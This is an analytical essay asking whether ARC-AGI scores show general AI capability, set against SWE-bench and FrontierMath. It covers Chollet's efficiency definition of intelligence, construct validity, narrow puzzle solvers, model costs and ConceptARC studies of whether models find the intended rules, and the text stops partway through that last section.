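# Can ARC-AGI Show General AI Capability? A Comparison with SWE-bench and FrontierMath

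## What would make a test score evidence of general capability

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems. ARC-AGI, short for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence, is a series of benchmarks made of small visual puzzles and, in its third version, games. François Chollet published the first set in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) while working at Google. He wanted tasks that a system could not pass by recalling its training data, and that people could solve without practice. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the series, claims in *ARC-AGI Series* that no other AI benchmark measures progress towards general intelligence.

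General capability is the ability to do well across many kinds of task, including kinds that nobody built or tuned the system for. No finite test shows this ability directly. A score records performance on particular tasks, and anyone who claims more has to argue from that performance to the general ability. Critics doubt that ARC-AGI's puzzles can support this argument, because a system might be very good at unfamiliar grids and poor at most of what people want from it. Other tests are closer to professional work. SWE-bench tests whether systems can repair faults in real software, and FrontierMath consists of research-level mathematics problems with checkable answers.

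### Novelty, breadth and realism

People who call a benchmark a test of general ability may mean that it resists memorisation, covers many kinds of task, or uses tasks that resemble real work. A test can have any one of these properties without the other two.

Resistance to memorisation matters because of contamination, the presence of test tasks or their answers in a system's training data. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, warns that contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith. It also describes how methods gradually come to fit a popular benchmark when a whole field keeps refining them against it. Chollet asked for a test set that neither the system nor its developers have seen, a condition he calls developer-aware generalization. His reason goes back to ANALOGY, a 1960s program that solved geometric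 puzzles from intelligence tests. Its developer had worked out the form of the puzzles himself and written the solution into code, so the program's results reflected his intelligence.

A test can be novel in this sense and still be narrow. The video-game tests CoinRun and Obstacle Tower give a system levels it has never seen, but, as Chollet points out, all the levels in each test belong to one game. The Arcade Learning Environment covers a wide range of Atari games, but developers know every game in advance and can train on each. A realistic test can lack both novelty and breadth. Bean and colleagues cite writing a correct database query from a plain-language request as a complete piece of real work. But a benchmark made only of such queries would cover a single skill, and its realism would not keep published questions out of training data.

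ARC-AGI is strong on novelty, but Chollet deliberately left out much of the rest of general capability, including language, pictures of everyday objects and real-world common sense.

### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

The reason for leaving them out is a distinction from psychology, which Chollet traces to Raymond Cattell. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, while crystallized intelligence is the knowledge and skill a person has already acquired. Chollet thinks most benchmarks measure something like crystallized intelligence, which developers can increase with enough built-in knowledge or training data. One of his examples is OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years of simulated play. Within days of its public release, players well below champion level found ways to beat it reliably.

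He proposed to measure how efficiently a system acquires skills, relative to a scope of tasks, to what the system knew beforehand and to the experience it went through. His formula, for the case where a system has to reach a set level of skill on each task, comes to this:

Intelligence over a scope = average over all tasks in the scope of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD ÷ (P + E) ]

The sum Σ runs over every curriculum C that brings the system to the required skill. The terms mean the following.

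- The scope is the set of tasks over which the average runs.
- ω is the value that the person doing the measuring places on a task. For a human-like form of intelligence, tasks that matter to people get weight and the others get none.
- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task.
- C is a curriculum, one possible sequence of training situations, responses and feedback, and p(C) is its probability. A system that learns the task only some of the time loses credit here.
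- GD is generalization difficulty: how much one would have to add to the simplest program that is perfect in training, given what the system already contains, to get a program that is good enough on the test.
- P stands for priors, the share of a solution that the system contains before training starts.
- E stands for experience, the relevant information, new to the system, that it receives while it learns.

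Chollet expresses GD, P and E through the lengths of the shortest possible computer programs. He illustrates generalization difficulty with two training points on a line, −0.75 labeled "false" and 0.15 labeled "true". "True if greater than zero" is among the shortest rules that fit both points, but it fails on a test point at −0.1 whose label is "true". A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right.

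As an example with invented numbers, suppose that ω and θ are 1, GD is 0.6, and two systems both always learn the task. A system with priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.2 scores 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2. A system that needed priors of 0.5 and experience of 0.7 scores 0.6 ÷ 1.2 = 0.5, although both end up equally skilled. If the scope widens to ten equally weighted kinds of task and the more efficient system cannot learn nine of them, it scores zero on those nine, and its average drops from 2 to 0.2.

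So breadth is part of the definition. Chollet says that general intelligence comes in degrees, that the degree depends partly on the scope, and that comparisons make sense only between systems with the same scope. A defender of ARC-AGI who relies on this definition must answer the charge of narrowness, because applying the formula requires saying which tasks the puzzles stand for.

Chollet's definition is also open to doubt, and he did not present it as the only valid one. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, one speaker accepts that efficient skill acquisition is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. This doubt has limited bearing on what ARC-AGI can show, because the difficulty about scope arises even if one accepts the definition in full.

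### The argument from puzzles to general capability

Set out as premises, the case for reading an ARC-AGI score as evidence of general capability runs like this:

1. General intelligence is efficiency in acquiring new skills over a wide scope of tasks, given limited priors and experience.
2. Each hidden ARC-AGI puzzle is new to the system and to its developers, and needs only basic notions such as object, number and simple shape.
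3. A system that solves most of the hidden puzzles is therefore efficient at learning new puzzles of this kind.
4. Learning new puzzles of this kind represents learning new skills in general. (This is the premise in dispute.)
5. A high score is therefore evidence of general capability.

Statistics can support the third step but not the fourth. Suppose a solver gets 360 of 400 hidden puzzles right, a score of 90%. If the 400 are a random sample from a larger pool, the standard error is the square root of 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 400, or 1.5 percentage points, and the 95% margin is about 3 points either way. The solver would probably get between 87% and 93% of the whole pool right. With 1,600 puzzles, the margin would halve. Neither margin applies to repairing a program or drafting a contract, because the pool contains no such tasks.

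Even a claim about "puzzles of this kind" needs some care, because there is no exact pool of puzzles to sample from. People write the puzzles by hand, and Chollet says that the full set of possible ARC tasks deliberately has no formal definition. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 82 approaches and found that scores fell by a factor of two to three between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, which share a format but differ in difficulty. The strongest commercial systems had narrowed that gap by early 2026. Gemini 3 Deep Think, for example, scored about 96% on ARC-AGI-1 and 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2.

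Chollet gave two reasons for the disputed premise. The first is that people's results on intelligence tests, which ARC resembles, predict their success across cognitive tasks. The second is that a solver that starts from the same basic notions as people should be able to handle a similar range of tasks. He called these claims "highly speculative" and said they might prove entirely wrong.

The argument from human test results is the weaker of the two, as Chollet's own discussion of chess shows. When a person plays chess well, observers can infer general intelligence, because nobody is born knowing chess and the person must have used general abilities to learn it. That inference fails for a machine that reaches the same skill in a different way, and the same problem seems to apply to grid puzzles. A correlation between puzzle scores and other abilities in people describes how human abilities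 are related, and researchers would have to establish it separately for each type of machine. The argument from shared starting notions is stronger, but a machine that starts with the same notions as people may not develop equally broad abilities. Much valuable work also depends on language, accumulated knowledge and long effort, none of which the original puzzles test.

In his 2019 paper, Chollet distinguishes broad generalization, which handles unforeseen situations within one wide category of related tasks, from extreme generalization, which handles wholly new tasks across many domains. He reserves the term "general intelligence" for the extreme form but writes that he designed ARC to measure the broad form. By his own classification, a high score therefore supports a claim of broad generalization, one level below the general intelligence that the benchmark's name suggests.

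The second premise can also be challenged. *The biggest mistake in AI research*, a personal blog essay by Hackett, argues that Chollet's condition on developers is unstable, because engineers need some information about a test to build anything for it, and whatever they know helps them guess what it contains. Language models make the problem worse because their training data include a lot about intelligence tests. Hackett concludes that any workable benchmark of this type will have unintelligent solutions. That seems too strong as a general law, because some tests are harder to guess than others, and new types of puzzle can make guessing harder. But the argument is a good reason not to treat a hidden test set as conclusive.

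Failure on ARC-AGI is easier to interpret than success. If ordinary people solve puzzles that a system cannot, the system lacks something that people have, unless the puzzle format itself is the obstacle. ARC Prize describes part of its mission as making benchmarks that highlight the remaining gap between AI and people. A system that succeeds on one of these benchmarks may still lack other abilities that people have.

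### Validity

In psychology, a test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the quality its makers say it measures, and predictive validity to the degree that its scores predict performance outside the test. A benchmark can rank systems consistently and still lack both.

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) makes the best-known case that "general" benchmarks lack construct validity. One of its two main examples is GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation. GLUE's creators collected about 30 proposals from colleagues and filtered them largely by practical criteria such as licensing and format. They ended up with two single-sentence tasks, two on similarity and paraphrase, and four on inference, all in English. Success on GLUE shows that a model can do these tasks. Raji and colleagues deny that it shows general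 language understanding, and they deny that adding more tasks would solve the problem.

Raji and colleagues discuss claims about vision and language, not artificial general intelligence, but their reasoning also applies here. They criticise test-makers for choosing tasks for convenience instead of working from a theory of the ability being tested. ARC-AGI does better on this point, because Chollet started from the "core knowledge" account of what infants understand about objects, goals, numbers and space. That theory specifies what knowledge a test-taker may bring to the puzzles, but it does not show that the puzzles are a fair sample of the problems people solve. The rival proposal faces the same objection, since adding software repair and research mathematics to ARC-AGI widens the range of tasks without showing that they are a fair sample.

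This weakness is common across the field. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence of construct validity, 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. These percentages are approximate because agreement between reviewers of the same article was moderate. The sample also omits benchmarks that industry laboratories release without peer review. Fairly large errors from either limitation would not change the overall pattern.

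The review's discussion of GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, resembles the ARC-AGI dispute. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of grade-school mathematics, but they are more cautious about treating it as a measure of logical reasoning. Scores can also depend on the harness, the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and may use during a test. GSM8K's creators gave their own model a calculator. Without one, a model is tested on arithmetic as well as reasoning, so a gap between scores obtained with and without a calculator may be weak evidence of a difference between the models.

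Saturation also limits what a score can show. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of saturation, one where the best two or three models score around 95% or more, and another where most models score above 90% and the test can no longer separate strong models from weak ones. The paper's results show that models with similar scores on one test can differ widely in a related skill. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek 3.1 scored 87.6%, 91% and 91.5% on a mathematics set called MATH 500, but 35%, 94% and 49% on one of the paper's own proof-writing tasks.

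In 2019, ARC-AGI lacked evidence of predictive validity. Chollet listed test validity as "not established" among the benchmark's weaknesses and proposed two ways to investigate it. Researchers could run large studies on people, as psychologists do for intelligence tests. Once AI systems could solve the puzzles, researchers could also check how far success on ARC carried over to useful work on other tasks.

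## ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, grid puzzles that narrow solvers can also pass

AI systems can now solve many puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, Chollet's original set, and in its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. Some of these systems are general language models, while others are narrow solvers, programs built or trained for this one benchmark and able to do little else.

### The puzzles and the hidden test sets

An ARC puzzle usually shows about three pairs of coloured grids. Each pair has an input and an output, and one unstated rule turns every input into its output. The solver then receives a new input grid and has to produce the matching output. Grids measure at most 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver must also work out the size of the output grid, and a single wrong cell makes the answer wrong. The current rules allow two attempts.

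In a simplified version of a puzzle from Chollet's 2019 paper, the first input-output pair starts with a red cell in column 1 and a blue cell in column 5 of the same row. In the output, the red cell has moved to column 4. Several rules fit this pair, including "move red three cells to the right" and "move red towards blue until they touch". The second pair rules out "three cells to the right", because red starts in row 1, blue is in row 4 of the same column, and red moves down to row 3. The test input has red in column 6 and blue in column 1 of the same row, so the correct output has red in column 2.

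This puzzle requires only the notions of objects, movement and contact. Chollet's list of core knowledge also includes goals, quantities up to about ten, and simple geometry such as symmetry and containment. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), the foundation's report on that year's competition, says that children typically acquire these notions before age four.

Restricting the puzzles to core knowledge limits what a solver has to know in advance, and two other design features are meant to stop it from recalling answers. First, every puzzle follows its own rule, and people write the puzzles by hand, because a developer who reverse-engineered a puzzle-generating program could solve everything it produced. Second, official scores come only from unpublished puzzles. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 fully private puzzles for the final scoring of competition entries and 120 semi-private ones,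 which ARC Prize does not publish but does show to commercial models through their providers' interfaces. Chollet and Knoop acknowledge that this carries some risk of leakage.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format and made the rules harder. According to Vahdati and colleagues, successful solvers had shown that most ARC-AGI-1 puzzles needed only one or two steps of reasoning, and that a program with enough computing power could try combinations until one worked. Many of the new puzzles need several steps, each depending on the result of the one before. Some use shapes as symbols whose meaning the solver has to infer, or rules that change with the context. The designers also made wrong answers look more plausible.

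ARC Prize describes both sets as fully solvable by people, which is true of groups of people. Two testers scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and together solved all of them. At least two members of the public solved each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. But Vahdati and colleagues report that the average online worker solved 77% of the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and that the average test-taker scored 60% on ARC-AGI-2. Arkoudas and Batzoglou give 66% for ARC-AGI-2. A system that scores 85% on ARC-AGI-2 therefore does much better than the average person who took the test.

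### Solvers built for the competition

The winner of the first public competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute-force program search. The developer of such a solver writes a library of small grid operations, such as "rotate", "crop to the largest object" or "fill enclosed areas". The solver then chains operations, runs each chain on the example inputs, and applies any chain that reproduces all the example outputs to the test input.

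The number of possible chains grows quickly with their length, which limits the method. A library of 100 operations gives 10,000 chains of two steps, which a computer can check almost instantly, but 10 billion chains of five steps. This helps explain why search had some success on ARC-AGI-1 and why ARC-AGI-2 uses puzzles that need longer chains. The intelligence in such a solver comes from the person who decided which operations grid puzzles were likely to need, much as the developer of ANALOGY did in the 1960s.

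Progress was slow until 2024, when the best competition score rose from 33% to 55.5% in a few months, as ARC Prize (2024) reported. The leading open-source entry, by a team called the ARChitects, reached 53.5% with test-time training. In this method, the developers first train a neural network on many puzzles. For each hidden puzzle, the program then trains the network further on that puzzle's example pairs before the network produces an answer. Three pairs are little to train on, so the program creates more by rotating, mirroring and recolouring the grids. For example, eight orientations and ten recolourings turn three pairs into 240. The extra training shifts the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, towards the puzzle's rule.

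NVARC, an entry by Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget, won the 2025 competition with a score of 24.03% on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, at a computing cost of $0.20 a puzzle. The runner-up scored 16.53% and the fifth-placed entry 6.53%. NVARC used a small language model, with 4 billion parameters, and built on the ARChitects' method by adding many synthetic puzzles for the first stage of training.

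The synthetic puzzles are hard to reconcile with Chollet's original aim. His 2019 paper says that a good test should not let anyone raise performance by sampling unlimited training data, and that ARC uses only tasks that do not lend themselves to this. Vahdati and colleagues report that the 2025 winners needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples to reach 24%. NVARC had still not seen the hidden puzzles, so its score does reflect some ability to handle new ones. But it had enormous experience with the format, which counts against a system under Chollet's definition of intelligence.

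### Very small networks trained on puzzles

Two much smaller networks attracted attention in 2025 because they beat large language models on ARC-AGI-1. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a network with 27 million parameters and reports a score of 40.3% on the public evaluation puzzles. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has a fast module and a slow one, a division its developers based on the brain. The fast module updates its internal state several times, then the slow module updates once, and the cycle repeats. An outer loop feeds the result back into the network, so it can revise its answer up to 16 times.

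HRM learned only from puzzles, including the example pairs from the puzzles it was later tested on and about 1,000 rotated, shifted or recoloured variants of each. The rules allow this because the training data excluded the test answers. At test time, HRM solved 1,000 variants of each test input, converted the answers back to the original orientation and colours, and submitted the two most common answers. Wang and colleagues saw the results as a step towards "universal computation and general-purpose reasoning systems".

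ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* gives reasons to doubt that reading. On hidden puzzles, HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1, at $1.48 a puzzle, and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. The ARC-AGI-1 score is an achievement for such a small network. With only 100 puzzles, its margin of error is about 9 points either way, so the drop from the public score may be partly due to chance. ARC Prize noted that a network overfitted to the public puzzles might have fallen to 10% or less. On ARC-AGI-2, HRM solved the equivalent of two or three puzzles out of 120, which ARC Prize did not count as meaningful progress.

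ARC Prize's researchers then changed one part of the system at a time to find out what produced the score.

- When they replaced the two brain-inspired modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size (the design behind most language models), the score came within about 5 percentage points of HRM's.
- The outer loop mattered much more. Allowing a single revision added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Most of this benefit came from revising during training. A network trained with 16 passes did over 15 points better than one trained with a single pass, even when both had only one pass at test time.
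- Removing all puzzles from the training data except the 400 under evaluation reduced the score only from 41% to 31%. Most of the performance therefore came from learning those particular puzzles, with little carried over from others.
- Training on 300 variants of each puzzle worked nearly as well as 1,000, and 30 variants came within 4% of the best result.

They also found a limit in HRM's design. When HRM produces an answer, it receives an input grid and a code that identifies the puzzle and the variant, but not the puzzle's example pairs. It has to learn during training which transformation goes with which code, so it cannot attempt a puzzle whose code was missing from its training data unless it is trained again.

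*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified the idea into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a single two-layer network with 7 million parameters. TRM keeps a current answer and a separate working state. It updates the working state six times, using the puzzle input and the answer, and then updates the answer. It runs this cycle three times in each improvement step, for up to 16 steps. TRM scored 44.6% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on those of ARC-AGI-2. Like HRM, it needs a learned code for every puzzle and every variant.

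Training TRM takes more computing power than its small size suggests. Training it for ARC took about three days on four high-end H100 processors, which McGovern's *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) describes as well beyond the computing limit of the 2025 competition. Jolicoeur-Martineau also trained separate networks for Sudoku and for mazes, and the best design differed between the two. The design that solved 87.4% of a set of very hard Sudokus solved none of the hard mazes, even when trained on mazes. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) lists architecture, computing at test time and task-specific priors as possible sources of TRM's ARC score, but how much each contributes is still unclear.

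CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, is even narrower. For each puzzle, it trains a new 76,000-parameter network from random parameters, using only that puzzle as data, and the resulting network can solve only that puzzle. It spends about 20 minutes per puzzle on one consumer graphics card, searching for the most compact description of the examples. It solves about 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles.

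### General models and the cost of their answers

General language models have also reached high scores. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model that writes out long reasoning before answering, scored about 88% on ARC-AGI-1. A survey by Vahdati and colleagues puts its cost at $4,500 a puzzle. About a year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 a puzzle, roughly 390 times less, though the survey attributes much of the saving to running fewer attempts in parallel.

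ARC-AGI-2, the hardest set of grid puzzles that ARC Prize had published, brought scores back down, but models nearly saturated it in under two years. In May 2025 o3 scored 3.0%. By early 2026 Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had reached 68.8%, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored higher. Later in 2026 the best verified score was 92.5%, and OpenAI's own results table lists 95.0%.

| System | Type | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
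|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program search (2020) | narrow | about 20% | – | – |
| ARChitects (2024) | narrow | 53.5% | – | – |
| NVARC (2025) | narrow | – | 24.03% | $0.20 |
| HRM, hidden puzzles (2025) | narrow | 32% | 2% | $1.48 and $1.68 |
| TRM, public puzzles (2025) | narrow | 44.6% | 7.8% | – |
| o3 preview (2024) | general | about 88% | – | $4,500 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (2025) | general | 90.5% | 54.2% | $11.64 (ARC-AGI-1) |
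| Gemini 3 Deep Think (2026) | general | about 96% | 84.6% | $7.17 and $13.62 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the systems faced different sets of puzzles under different limits.

Software around a model can also raise its score considerably. The company Poetiq wrote a harness that makes Gemini 3 Pro propose a solution, check it and revise it. Chollet and colleagues verified that it raised the score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, while the cost rose from $0.81 to $31 a puzzle. The approach works because the harness can test a proposed rule against each puzzle's example outputs, a kind of check that much ordinary work doesn't offer.

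### What a narrow solver's score does to the inference

A high score is good evidence of general capability only if general systems reach it much more often than narrow ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that nine in ten general systems would score above 40% on ARC-AGI-1. If one in ten narrow solvers also did, such a score would multiply the odds that a system is general by 9. If six in ten did, it would multiply them by only 1.5. A large cash prize raises the proportion of narrow solvers that score well, because it encourages people to build them for that purpose.

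ARC-AGI-1 scores can rank a narrow solver above a more generally capable model. DeepSeek R1, a general language model with 671 billion parameters, can hold a conversation and write programs, and it scored 15.8%. TRM, which has almost 100,000 times fewer parameters and cannot read text, scored 44.6%. Even if TRM lost as many points on hidden puzzles as HRM did, it would still score far higher than R1.

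These solvers undermine the fourth premise of the argument set out earlier but leave the third largely intact. CompressARC learns each puzzle from a handful of examples with almost no prior knowledge, which comes close to what Chollet meant by efficient skill acquisition. It shows that a procedure can learn grid puzzles efficiently without being able to learn anything else.

By February 2026, however, no narrow solver had come near the scores of the best general models. The highest competition results were 55.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 24% on ARC-AGI-2. In ARC Prize's own assessment, Chollet and colleagues write that engineering is now the main obstacle to closing the accuracy gap on both sets, while closing the efficiency gap still needs new science. If they are right, a narrow solver could reach 85%, the threshold for the competition's grand prize, without any advance in generality, so it is risky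 to assume that only a general system can score above that.

Defenders of ARC can reply that solving the puzzles was only ever a necessary condition for general capability, not a sufficient one, so TRM's results do not count against the benchmark. Wang and colleagues similarly describe ARC's purpose as exposing current obstacles to general intelligence. If the defenders are right, ARC can still be used to find shortcomings, but a high score does not show generality. A rise in the score also may not be progress towards general intelligence, because it may come from better puzzle-solving alone.

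Another reply is to limit cost, which is a reasonable answer to brute force but does little against narrow solvers. Chollet always cared about efficiency, the competition limits computing, and few people would say that a system that spends $4,500 on a puzzle has shown human-like intelligence. But narrow solvers are often cheap. NVARC costs $0.20 a puzzle, about one-seventieth of what Gemini 3 Deep Think costs on ARC-AGI-2. To count against narrow solvers, a cost limit would have to cover the training, the synthetic data and the developers' time, most of which a price per puzzle leaves out.

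The most persuasive reply seems to be that the same score can mean different things for different systems. A general model can already write, translate and program. If it also solves grid puzzles that nobody prepared it for, it can handle one more unfamiliar kind of task. TRM's score doesn't show this kind of breadth, because its developer built it for puzzles. On this view, interpreting a score requires knowing how the system became able to earn it, and the strength of the evidence from general models depends on how much their developers prepared them for ARC.

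There is evidence that general models have been trained on ARC puzzles. When ARC Prize verified Gemini 3 Deep Think, it gave the model grids as plain arrays of digits, with no mention of ARC or of colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are the colours ARC uses. Chollet and colleagues conclude that the underlying model's training included a good deal of ARC data. They argue that hidden puzzles offer less protection when they closely resemble the public ones, because a model can overfit to the type of puzzle without having seen the answers. They believe this is happening with both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but they cannot say whether the laboratories intended it or how much it raises scores.

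The colour codes alone do not prove deliberate tuning, since ARC data are widely available online. But laboratories do have a motive to tune for ARC, as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all reported ARC scores when they described new models in 2025. A general model's score is probably still better evidence of breadth than TRM's, but it no longer shows how the model handles a kind of task it has never seen.

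### Objections to the puzzles themselves

Even a perfectly clean score would not show what the puzzles measure. ARC looks like Raven's Progressive Matrices, a well-validated intelligence test in which people complete visual patterns. In their paper on ProofGrid, their own benchmark of writing and checking logical proofs, Arkoudas and Batzoglou warn against treating ARC as valid because of this resemblance. People taking Raven's test pick an answer from a list, while an ARC solver has to construct the whole answer, which takes much more search. The two tests may therefore draw on different abilities, and nobody has yet shown that ARC scores track fluid intelligence.

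They also object to the exclusion of language. A leading theory in psychometrics divides fluid reasoning into deductive, quantitative and inductive parts, and they think ARC covers only the inductive part, using only figures. The most important abstractions in science and mathematics, such as "natural selection" or "random variable", have no visible form, and people handle them through language. This seems right, and it bears on the fourth premise, because a solver can do very well on grids without having to state or follow an argument, or form a concept that it cannot draw.

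They also cite an error analysis which found that about 80% of models' mistakes on ARC tasks came from misreading the grid rather than from faulty reasoning about it. People easily group cells into objects, while a language model may receive the same grid as rows of digits. If that analysis is right, a model could reason well and still fail the test, which casts doubt even on the claim that ARC is a necessary condition. This objection was stronger when models were failing, but with the best scores above 90%, misreading can no longer be much of an obstacle for the leading systems.

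Finally, Arkoudas and Batzoglou point out that many strong solvers write small programs, often using language models trained on vast amounts of code. These solvers therefore draw on knowledge of programming languages, even though the puzzles contain no language. This weakens Chollet's argument, which depends on shared starting notions.

### From Chollet's 2019 claims to ARC Prize's present ones

Chollet wrote that if a program solved ARC at human level, people would be able to program an AI with a handful of demonstrations, and it could then do a wide range of tasks that normally require human-like fluid intelligence. He warned that programs might solve ARC through unintelligent shortcuts, and planned public competitions that he expected to expose any shortcuts quickly. Judging by HRM, TRM and NVARC, the competitions did expose them, roughly as he intended.

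ARC Prize now claims less for these two puzzle sets. Chollet and colleagues call them a valuable indicator of progress in AI reasoning. They say that current systems can reliably automate a field when the training data cover the relevant knowledge and the answers can be checked. They count ARC-AGI-2 among such fields, along with competition mathematics and competitive programming, and describe these fields as still fairly narrow. On this account, a high score shows that systems can automate one more checkable field, which is a much weaker ability than learning almost any human task from a few demonstrations.

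Critics accuse ARC Prize of moving the goalposts because, each time AI systems master a version, the foundation releases a harder one and says that general intelligence has not arrived. The accusation is weak if it means that ARC Prize acted in bad faith. Chollet wrote in 2019 that he would keep adding tasks and that an interactive format would be better. Chollet and his collaborators announced ARC-AGI-2 in 2022, more than two years before o3's result, according to Vahdati and colleagues. In December 2024, before ARC-AGI-2 came out, Chollet also gave a general criterion: artificial general intelligence will have arrived when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI.

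The charge is stronger as a complaint about what the scores can establish. Leading models now exceed the average person's score on both puzzle sets, which is close to the event Chollet's 2019 hope was about. ARC Prize responds that knowledge of the format has inflated the results. That may well be true, but ARC Prize offered the explanation after the fact and admits it cannot measure the effect. The 2024 criterion does not help either. No score on an existing benchmark could satisfy it, because it depends on whether test designers can still think of something new, and in 2026 they did, with the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3.

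## Whether correct ARC answers rest on the intended rules

An ARC score counts the output grids a solver got right, regardless of how it found them. A puzzle's designer has a particular rule in mind, such as "keep the objects inside the frame", but three examples usually fit other rules too. If a model often finds one of those instead, its score still measures its success on the puzzles but is weaker evidence that it can form the abstract concepts they are supposed to test. This is a problem of construct validity, and researchers at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico have worked on it since 2023.

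### ConceptARC, puzzles grouped by concept

Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) argue in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* that solving one puzzle is weak evidence that a solver understands the concept behind it, because a solver that gets a counting puzzle right may have used something other than counting. They therefore wrote 160 new puzzles, ten for each of 16 concepts, including "inside and outside", "above and below" and "same and different". The ten puzzles for a concept use it in different ways. For example, one puzzle about sameness requires the solver to keep the objects that share a shape, and another requires it to keep the lines that share a direction. A solver that gets most of a concept's ten puzzles right probably understands the concept.

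Each puzzle has three test inputs, for a total of 480. ConceptARC's puzzles are meant to be easy for people. The 415 online participants in the final sample had three guesses per input and averaged about 91% across the concepts. GPT-4 averaged 19%. The program-search solver that won the 2020 competition averaged 51%, far above its score on the hidden ARC puzzles, so ConceptARC is much easier than ARC.

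### How the researchers compared models with people

Two years later, reasoning models had caught up with people on this kind of puzzle. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave the 480 test inputs to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each model had one attempt per input and had to return an output grid and the rule behind it in plain words. The text format presented each grid as rows of digits, one digit per colour, as in ARC Prize's own tests, and the image format presented it as a picture. They ran both formats with and without access to Python.

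The human answers were unpublished data from the 2023 experiment. Beger and colleagues say these participants were recruited through Prolific, which supplied 211 of the 415 people in that experiment. Participants saw only images and drew their answers in a grid editor. The new analysis counted only their first guesses, which were 73% accurate.

The team then sorted the stated rules into three classes. An intended rule uses the idea the designer had in mind, an unintended rule fits all the examples in some other way, and a wrong rule fails on at least one example. One puzzle, in which the solver must remove the top and bottom objects, produced all three. Claude stated the intended rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, then by colour number, and remove the first two. This fits every example, although the colour numbers are arbitrary. o3 proposed removing all the smallest shapes,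 which does not fit the examples.

One member of the team labelled each rule and a second reviewed the label. As a check, four annotators separately labelled the same 192 rules. Pairs of annotators agreed on 84.8% of the labels on average, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The labels are good enough to show large differences between models, but a gap of a few points means little.

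### Accuracy and rule quality side by side

The model results below are for medium reasoning effort with Python available. In the last column, the text-format figures combine the study's percentages for correct and incorrect grids.

| Solver | Format | Correct grids | Intended rule, among correct grids | Intended rule, among all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | text | 75.6% | 72.7% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | text | 60.4% | 72.4% | 46% |
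| Claude Sonnet 4 | text | 55.0% | 80.3% | 57% |
| People | image | 73% | 74.0% to 91.1% | unknown |
| o3 | image | 29.2% | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | image | 5.8% | 78.6% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | image | 6.9% | 57.6% | 14.4% |

The share of correct human answers that rest on the intended rule is given as a range because about 19% of the rules behind those answers were missing or too unclear to classify. Counting none of these as intended gives 74.0%, and excluding them gives 91.1%. The 2023 experiment also collected rules only after correct answers, so nobody knows how often people found the intended rule but drew the grid wrongly.

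With text input, o3 gave an unintended or wrong rule for 27% of its correct grids, and people did so for about 7% of theirs. o3 was slightly more accurate than people. If only correct grids with an intended rule count, o3's accuracy falls to about 55%, and people score between 54% and 68%, depending on how unclear rules are counted. The data support the claim that people rely on unintended rules less often than o3, but don't show whether people did better overall.

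With text input, o3 got 20 percentage points more grids right than Claude, but the two stated the intended rule equally often. Claude had found the intended rule in 30% of the cases where its grid was wrong, compared with 9% for o3. A few of Claude's grids were marked wrong only because of their format, and accepting unrequested formats raises its accuracy from 55.0% to 59.2%.

### A shortcut that gives the right grid

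In another ConceptARC puzzle, the input is a row of coloured cells and the output is a single cell in the colour of the middle one. Claude's stated rule was instead to find the colour numbers that appear least often and return the second smallest of them, or the only one if there is just one. This rule fits every example and gives the correct test answer. Gemini's stated rule was nearly the same.

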